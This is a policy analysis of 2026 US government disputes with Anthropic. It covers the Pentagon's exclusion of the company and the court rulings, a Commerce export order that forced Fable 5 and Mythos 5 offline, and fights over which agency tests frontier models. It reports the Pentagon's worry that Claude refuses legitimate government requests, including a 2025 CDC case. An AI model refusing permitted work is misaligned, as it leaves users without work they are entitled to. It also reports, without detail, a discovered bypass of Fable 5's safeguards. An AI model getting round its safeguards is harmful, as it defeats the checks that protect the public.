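On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all three measures before her but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military AI supply during a war. After that ruling, civilian agencies could use Claude, but the Pentagon's exclusion remained in force.

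The final rulings were split in the same way. On 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for protected speech and denied it a hearing beforehand, and that the designation was arbitrary and violated section 3252. She also found no basis in the statute for the contractor ban. The government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

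### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who builds a model into an operation needs it to work when ordered to, and this holds even if Anthropic is not malicious. Anthropic openly trains restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company also had contractual limits, and the majority thought their application to a live operation was uncertain. Judge Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

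The majority found that this worry fit the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic replied that it cannot change a model, switch it off or see what users type once it has delivered the model for use on Pentagon systems. The government offered no evidence against this in San Francisco and retreated from its claim that the company had a back door. Lin also pointed out that when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

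Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a reasonable point about a department with a 30-day adoption target. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers reduce the danger by testing each new version before approving it, but tests reveal refusals only in situations the testers thought to try.

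The same is true of every other developer's models, however. The Pentagon conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its refusal to sign set the company apart, so the Pentagon's argument depends on whether refusing a contract term is evidence of how a supplier will behave in secret.

Anthropic's refusal to accept the term may be some evidence that it would tamper with its models. A company that would rather lose a $200 million agreement than permit a use clearly cares about the limit, and might build that preference into its next model. But a company that planned to tamper with its product would have every reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. The government also told Lin's court that Anthropic could "surreptitiously" alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the risk that the Pentagon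 cited for excluding the company.

A narrower measure, such as keeping Claude out of weapons and active operations, might have met the Pentagon's concern. Lin found nothing in the record to show which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That examination would have been slow, but a ban limited to certain uses might not have required it.

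### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued that the government had stretched procurement law beyond its intended use in order to punish the company for speaking out.

Anthropic's legal position is strongest under section 3252. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". That description poorly fits a domestic company that openly refuses a contract term and offers to help its customer find another supplier, as Amodei did repeatedly. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

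The 2018 Act is less favourable to Anthropic because Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Henderson still thought the exclusion unlawful. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the company expected to replace Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) made a similar criticism, arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggested a different kind of threat.

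If motive is irrelevant, the majority's reading could also cover any developer that trains refusals into a model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological or nuclear weapons, for example, and that also denies the user a function. The secretary would then be choosing whom to exclude from a group that includes most of the industry, and the Act's other requirements, such as necessity, would be almost the only limits on that choice.

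The courts disagree about retaliation. Lin relied on the posts of 27 February, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and on his announcement of the punishment before anyone had made the required findings. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

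The D.C. Circuit majority drew a different conclusion from the same dates, as an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after the company's final refusal of the term. The judges concluded that Anthropic's refusal, not its advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

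Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and the refusal itself, so the dates cannot show which one led to the exclusion. The useful test is whether the Pentagon would have treated a company that refused in private the same way. Lin required the government to show that it would have, and found that it had failed to. The D.C. Circuit instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. According to Michael's memo, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when the company went to the press, which gives each side some support.

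A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should stop using it, or why a company that sells boots to the Army should have to end an unrelated deal with Anthropic. Those broader measures were before Lin but not before the D.C. Circuit, so the evidence of retaliation was stronger in her case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which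 the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

### The agencies that still wanted Anthropic's models

On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, Anthropic announced Mythos. It limited the preview to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for a wider release. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two sources who said the NSA was among the users, one of whom said use was spreading within the Pentagon. The sources did not know what the NSA was doing with the model. Most organisations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses.

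The reports that the NSA used Mythos rely on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. But Lin cited them as a reason to doubt that officials feared sabotage, and the government gave her no evidence to explain the use. The six-month phase-out does little to explain it either, because it was meant to let the Pentagon replace products it already had, and Mythos was new. The NSA may have had special permission, but that would suggest that a less intrusive measure than full exclusion was available.

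The White House was also making plans for Mythos. On 17 April Amodei met the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent, who had cut off Claude at the Treasury six weeks earlier. Axios reported that the next steps would involve departments other than the Pentagon. The Office of Management and Budget was preparing procedures for agencies to use the model, according to news reports that Lin cited. Some defence officials still held that Anthropic could not be trusted in a crisis, while others in the administration wanted the quarrel to end so they could use the company's tools.

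The disagreements continued into the autumn. The Air Force sent contractors a letter about Anthropic in July and reversed its position within a month. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael made opposing public statements about the company.

### Missions, personal conflict or bargaining

Agency missions explain the events after April fairly well. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to the NSA, and to the Treasury in its work on financial security. The Treasury's change of course between March and April supports this explanation, because its secretary and duties stayed the same. By April, Anthropic had a model that mattered to those duties, and Lin had blocked the order against using it.

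Differences in agencies' missions explain less of what happened in February. Agencies with very different work all dropped Claude within days, and most of them had no stake in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own mission also did not change between July 2025, when it signed an agreement with Anthropic while the two limits were in force, and January 2026, when Hegseth decided that no AI contract could have such limits.

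The public posts contain plenty of personal hostility. Amodei was scathing too, dismissing the safeguards in rival OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater" in an internal message to staff on 27 February. The government later relied on this message in court, but it probably did not cause the designation, because the press published it only on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the determination. The private emails between Michael and Amodei remained polite throughout. Anger at the top may explain the tone and reach of the measures, but the two negotiators seem to have got along well enough to keep exchanging drafts.

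The best evidence that the threats were a bargaining tactic is what Michael wrote that week. In his memo of 2 March, he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, he sent Amodei new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time. Rivalry between agencies cannot explain the difference, since both documents came from one official. The two documents make sense together if he was using the designation as leverage for a deal he still expected to get. Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly reached an agreement after punishing the company in public.

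Hegseth's two threats in February also fit this explanation, since both would put pressure on a company to sign. Forcing a suspected saboteur to supply military software would be a strange way to reduce the risk of sabotage. Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it, but the threats do not quite contradict each other, because a government can depend on a supplier that it distrusts.

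Bargaining with Anthropic does not by itself explain why the Pentagon kept the exclusion after the talks failed. Hegseth refused to reconsider it on 3 June, and government lawyers defended it through the summer. Hegseth may have been thinking of other suppliers. The "any lawful use" term was supposed to go into every AI contract, and if Anthropic had kept its limits without penalty, its competitors could have asked for their own. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement describes the same pressure from the supplier's side. Hegseth and Michael may also have come to believe what the memo said. If the Pentagon keeps the policy after both men leave, that will be better evidence than any available so far that the policy reflects the department's mission.

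A state with a single set of aims might also have refused Anthropic's terms. A government can rationally want its own laws to be the only limits on its armed forces, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. Such a state could also have kept Claude out of weapons and operations while using Mythos to find flaws in its own networks, but that would have required a narrower exclusion than the one Hegseth signed. It would also have decided whether it wanted to remove Anthropic or get a better contract before telling every other agency to stop using the company's products.

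## The Commerce order that cut off the NSA

In April 2026 the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had excluded the company. In June parts of the agency lost access to the next version, Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department order. Commerce has no authority over the NSA, and its order did not concern the government's own use of AI.

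On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to suspend access covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which made government review of new models voluntary.

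### How an export rule became a shutdown

US export control law can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. "Technology" here includes the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

A new public rule takes time because the public usually gets to comment first. The bureau can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

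The letter to Anthropic was much broader. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter nonetheless required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

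The export rules cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign. Press reports that the order barred green card holders were therefore probably wrong.

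It is doubtful whether using a model counts as releasing technology. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not yet cover it.

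Commerce could answer that a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But as the Harvard essay points out, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal framework plausible on its face but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

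The order led to a full shutdown because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many people also reach a model indirectly, through software other companies have built on it. If a million foreign nationals had tried to use the models and a hastily built check had stopped 99.9 percent of them, the remaining thousand would each have been a possible violation, and the letter threatened criminal penalties.

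Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the order would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### What the NSA lost and what it may have kept

American analysts at the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic had disabled it for everyone, not because the letter barred them from using it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two people familiar with the matter. One said that some analysts learned on a Friday, apparently 19 June, that they would lose access. The other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. This is plausible, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

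The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, seem to have been affected most. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the teams had lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. White House and intelligence officials had been pushing for a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Without one, part of the agency relied on a programme that Anthropic ran mainly for private companies.

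Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving an agency that can confirm its analysts' citizenship. But Anthropic's own foreign employees could not lawfully work with the model either, and a partial shutdown would have been risky after the secretary had just said he wanted the models offline.

### Three accounts of the motive

Anthropic and several officials agree that one trigger for the order was the discovery by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico instead that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback.

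The disagreement is over how serious the finding was. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including a rival's, could produce the same results. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some US officials also considered Amazon's document misleading. On this finding, the evidence favours Anthropic. Officials still had some reason to worry, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release.

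The second account concerns China, and much less of it is publicly confirmed. One person told Semafor that the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The Washington Post then reported more details, which Herrera and Nolan relay. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Project Glasswing, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China.

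A source close to Anthropic confirmed that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company and said Anthropic had done so quickly. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. None of these reports establishes that anyone in China used the model. The Post's version makes Amazon's warning look less decisive, but Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes, as a reason for caution, that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.

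Distrust of Anthropic's partner list would explain better than the bypass why the order included Mythos 5, and the NSA lost its access because Mythos 5 was included. The Amazon finding concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations with some safeguards already removed, so the bypass gave them little that they lacked. Officials may also simply have treated the two as one model.

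The third account comes from the NSA's own tests. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Another official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

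Officials have confirmed anonymously that the test took place and that Mythos found flaws in sensitive systems, but they have not confirmed that it broke into almost all of them. The NSA declined to comment. Neither official linked the test to the export order. The closest anyone came was a remark in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), where an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened".

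### Who took part

Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest list of the officials involved on 12 June. Together with Axios' account of the later talks, it shows how differently the government made and reversed the decision.

| Office | Decision of 12 June | Talks that followed |
|---|---|---|
| President | Directed Lutnick to act, by one official's account | Discussed AI with allies at the G7 summit |
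| White House chief of staff (Wiles) | Met other senior officials that morning | No reported part in the technical talks |
| Treasury (Bessent) | Received Amazon's warning; pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 | Sent its chief information officer to technical talks |
| National cyber director (Cairncross) | Pressed Amodei alongside Bessent | Joined technical talks |
| Commerce (Lutnick) | Signed the letter | His department's teams led the talks |
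| CAISI, Commerce's testing unit | Role in the decision unclear | Rejected Anthropic's first fixes |
| NSA | Accounts conflict | Rejected Anthropic's first fixes |

Officials and people close to Anthropic describe the calls differently. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours". People close to Anthropic said that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without giving details of the threat.

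Three claims about the NSA seem to conflict, but they could all be true. The Inquirer's sources said that NSA officials were not involved in the decision. A White House official told Politico that someone had asked the agency to check Amazon's findings. The Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency could have checked the findings without approving the order, and it could have wanted tighter limits on foreign access without expecting to lose its own.

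Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their formal sign-off. Fewer agencies can therefore block an "is informed" letter than can block the licence it requires.

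However, a review might not have saved the NSA's access to Mythos 5. The Pentagon would have taken part, but Hegseth responded to the shutdown by posting that "every passing day" proved him right to expel Anthropic. The NSA would have had to persuade the Pentagon, its parent department, to object.

Kessler also said that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks rather than a phone call, and that such evaluations were CAISI's job. This is hard to reconcile with the Inquirer's report that Commerce's own testing had found no significant concerns with Fable 5. The Amazon finding may have changed the assessment, but if so, Commerce had less than two days to make a new one.

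### How Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, and that CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough. The NSA thus helped prolong a shutdown that had taken a tool from some of its own staff. The people judging the safeguards may have worked in a different part of the agency from those who had lost access.

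On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations could regain access to the model, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown was by then meeting Lutnick and other officials, and that Amodei's hands-off role had helped to reduce friction. But one of Axios' sources denied that Amodei had ever stepped back.

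Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 returned more gradually because Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access beyond the first group of American organisations. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) lists the NSA among the affected users but gives no date for the agency regaining access.

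As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work already under way.

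Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the talks had to settle more than a weakness in Fable 5. The promises of access and warning would make more sense as a way to rebuild trust, since they gave officials a better chance of learning about the next problem directly from Anthropic.

### Whether the agencies were in conflict

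The evidence points to a presidential decision with an unplanned side effect. The official who spoke to Axios said that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, and Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the president had agreed with the concerns. Treasury, Commerce, the cyber director and the chief of staff worked towards the same result within about a day. No account describes Commerce trying to take a model from the NSA, or the NSA fighting to keep it. This is much closer to Krasner's picture of presidential power than to the long argument between the CIA and the Air Force over the Predator.

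Commerce probably overlooked the NSA's access, because cutting it off worked against one of the order's stated aims. If the models had to stay locked until the government had secured its own systems, the red teams looking for weaknesses in those systems should have been among the last users to lose access. The first letter could have exempted federal agencies and the Anthropic staff who served them, as the second exempted trusted partners. Officials may have knowingly accepted a short interruption, especially if older versions still worked, but neither Politico's nor Axios' account of the 12 June calls mentions the NSA's access.

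Allison's Model II, which stresses routines, explains the form of the Commerce order better than its purpose. The White House wanted two models offline. The new executive order gave it no power to compel that, but Commerce could send a letter the same day. Such letters were designed to keep technology from foreigners, so the order set a rule based on nationality, even though the concern was about any user who might bypass the safeguards.

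Bureaucratic politics had more influence on how the order ended. Anthropic had to satisfy CAISI and the NSA, and the models returned only after various agency heads had approved the changes. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the work had been meant "to ensure alignment across the US Government". It took more than two weeks to get the agreement needed to lift the order, although one minister's signature had been enough to impose it.

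Hostility towards Anthropic is the main alternative explanation. The government did not impose such an order on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could reproduce what Amazon had found, and Hegseth was openly pleased. But many officials wanted to work with Anthropic, and the White House was pushing for the NSA contract. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Hostility may have made officials more willing to believe the worst of Amodei's answers, but it does not explain why they restored the models so soon.

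A state with one set of aims might still have taken Fable 5 offline while it checked Amazon's finding, but it would have had little reason to take Mythos 5 from its own red teams at the same time. Parts of one agency lost at most a few weeks of work as a result, and less if the older versions remained in use.

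## The dispute over who tests frontier models

In the June talks over Fable 5, Anthropic had to satisfy two testers, the Commerce Department's CAISI and the NSA. Officials had been arguing since the spring about which part of the government should test new frontier models before release. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep the job, while the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) wanted the intelligence agencies to take it over.

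### CAISI's voluntary agreements

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release, and its researchers test what the models can do. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026.

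By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Without these versions, testers might see a model refuse to write an attack program and learn little about whether it could write one. The new agreements also allowed tests in classified settings.

CAISI ran an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Through this group, experts from across the government could join evaluations and regularly commented on them. National security agencies could therefore already take part in civilian testing, and the dispute that followed was mostly about who would be in charge.

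The announcement called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. A software trade group welcomed this, calling CAISI "the right institutional home" for such work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. But on the same day, sources at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with a different effort involving the West Wing and the National Security Council (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)).

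The centre was also short of money and politically vulnerable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. In April, before the argument about where testing belonged became public, the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns used to work.

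### A deleted page and a cancelled signing

The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. CAISI's staff were told to take it down but not why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), and neither the White House nor Commerce would comment on the record. An industry source described a dispute over whether testing belonged in Commerce or on the national security side of the government. That may explain the deletion, but Commerce leaders could also have ordered it because they did not want to get ahead of the president.

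Officials also contradicted one another in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that future models might go through an approval process like the one for drugs. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the outside adviser David Sacks quickly played this down. Hassett then said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy" to approve AI.

ONCD proposed a large evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies (The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*). Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Another group of aides thought any regulation would slow American companies down.

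ONCD's proposal would have given the new centre to another organisation, which is unusual for an office trying to expand its authority. With a few dozen staff, ONCD could hardly have run a laboratory itself. It may simply have believed that tests of hacking ability belonged in a secure setting. Commerce's position is easier to predict from its interests, since it was defending a unit it already had.

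President Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing in front of technology executives on 21 May, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken with Trump since the previous evening. A source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation". Trump said parts of the order might get in the way of the American lead over China.

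The rivalry between Commerce and the intelligence agencies probably did not cause the cancellation. The reported objections were to the policy as a whole, and they came from the president and people outside the departments. This fits Krasner's point about presidential power, since months of drafting by several offices mattered little once the president disliked the result.

Trump signed a version of the order without ceremony on 2 June. The Associated Press reported that it was not clear at first how much the text had changed (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The Next Web describes the May draft as giving CAISI a formal mandate, which the final order does not. If that description is accurate, CAISI lost a good deal in those twelve days. In May, industry sources were already questioning Treasury's prominent role, so it was not a late addition.

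### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), splits testing and the related security work among many offices. The last column of the table lists some bodies that might have expected a role. The leading agencies may still involve others in the work on the benchmark and framework "as appropriate".

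| Task | Lead | Must consult | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework | Treasury; the Pentagon through the NSA; Homeland Security through CISA | Chief of staff through the national cyber director; White House science adviser; Commerce through NIST | CAISI; director of national intelligence; Energy |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National cyber director; science adviser; CISA director; others from the Pentagon as appropriate | Treasury; Commerce |
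| Choose trusted partners for early access | "The Federal Government", together with developers | Nobody specified | Any particular office |
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director; NSA; CISA | Commerce |
| Help agencies and local bodies get security tools, including covered models | CISA | Office of Management and Budget; national security adviser; national cyber director | Commerce; Treasury |

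A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models by score. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which presumably include finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The benchmarking process and the threshold are secret, although officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers.

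The order is unclear about who sets the threshold. It directs the three lead agencies to determine it, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Taken literally, that means the NSA director sets the threshold. Horizon reads the sentence as giving the director the power to designate each model, which seems to be what the drafters intended. On either reading, a Pentagon official has the final say and must consult CISA and two White House offices, but not Commerce. NIST can comment on how to build the test but has no guaranteed say in interpreting the results.

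Even careful readers had trouble identifying a lead agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the lead agency first for each of the order's tasks, but it lists the voluntary framework twice, once with the NSA first and once with Treasury first. It also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear who should do the technical work on the benchmark.

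Under the order, the framework was meant to let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release. But if a developer gave those partners two weeks with the model before releasing it publicly, officials could first see it 44 days before the public did.

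An earlier draft had discussed giving the government 90 days of access before public release, according to a source quoted by The Portland Medium. Anthropic's releases show why developers would care whether a review takes 90 days or 30. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. A 90-day review of Mythos 5 would have had to begin by 11 March, about four weeks before the company announced the preview. A 30-day review could have started on 10 May.

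The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so Commerce could still use export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later. The president's promise that reviews would be voluntary applied only to reviews under the order, not to other actions the government could take on a model.

After weeks of arguing over which agency should do what, the drafters divided the work inside the government in some detail. But the provisions for developers refer only to "the Federal Government". A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with the government to choose partners. This wording reflects the unitary-state assumption. The framework due by 1 August could have corrected it by naming an office for developers to contact.

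### The halt on CAISI's publications

A week after the signing, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who ordered the halt, which was to last until agencies had implemented the executive order. Rivalry may have been a motive, since Cairncross's office had proposed the rival evaluation centre, but officials could also reasonably have paused publication while they decided what a classified testing system should keep secret.

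The Standing wrongly describes CAISI as having published more than 40 evaluations. NIST's figure was for completed evaluations, and many of the results stayed private. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The public therefore lost less information about American models in the halt than it would have if CAISI had published all its evaluations.

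Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June, arguing that open findings help outside researchers and the companies that build on their work (Budd, 2026). His examples were CAISI's reports warning American businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. These are good examples because the reports served a national security purpose by being public. Secrecy could still have protected the testing methods, but CAISI might have withheld those and published the conclusions.

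Senator Budd's letter praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI work alongside the agency, rather than replace it, and resume publishing where possible. Budd also wrote that the NSA director can decide when to share assessments with developers, but the order gives that power to the lead agencies jointly. Budd's request about CAISI, a small unit, went to seven officials. The letter was addressed to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, with copies to the chief of staff, the NSA director and three cabinet secretaries, including the one in charge of CAISI.

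Commerce was no longer speaking publicly about frontier models, at least for a time, but it continued to work on model testing. CAISI kept testing through the summer, according to Transformer's sources. On 27 July NIST launched a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models in selected areas using its own data (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The August framework

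The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but would not publish it. The executive order made the benchmark secret, but not the framework. An official defended the decision in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final text with those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and a few others.

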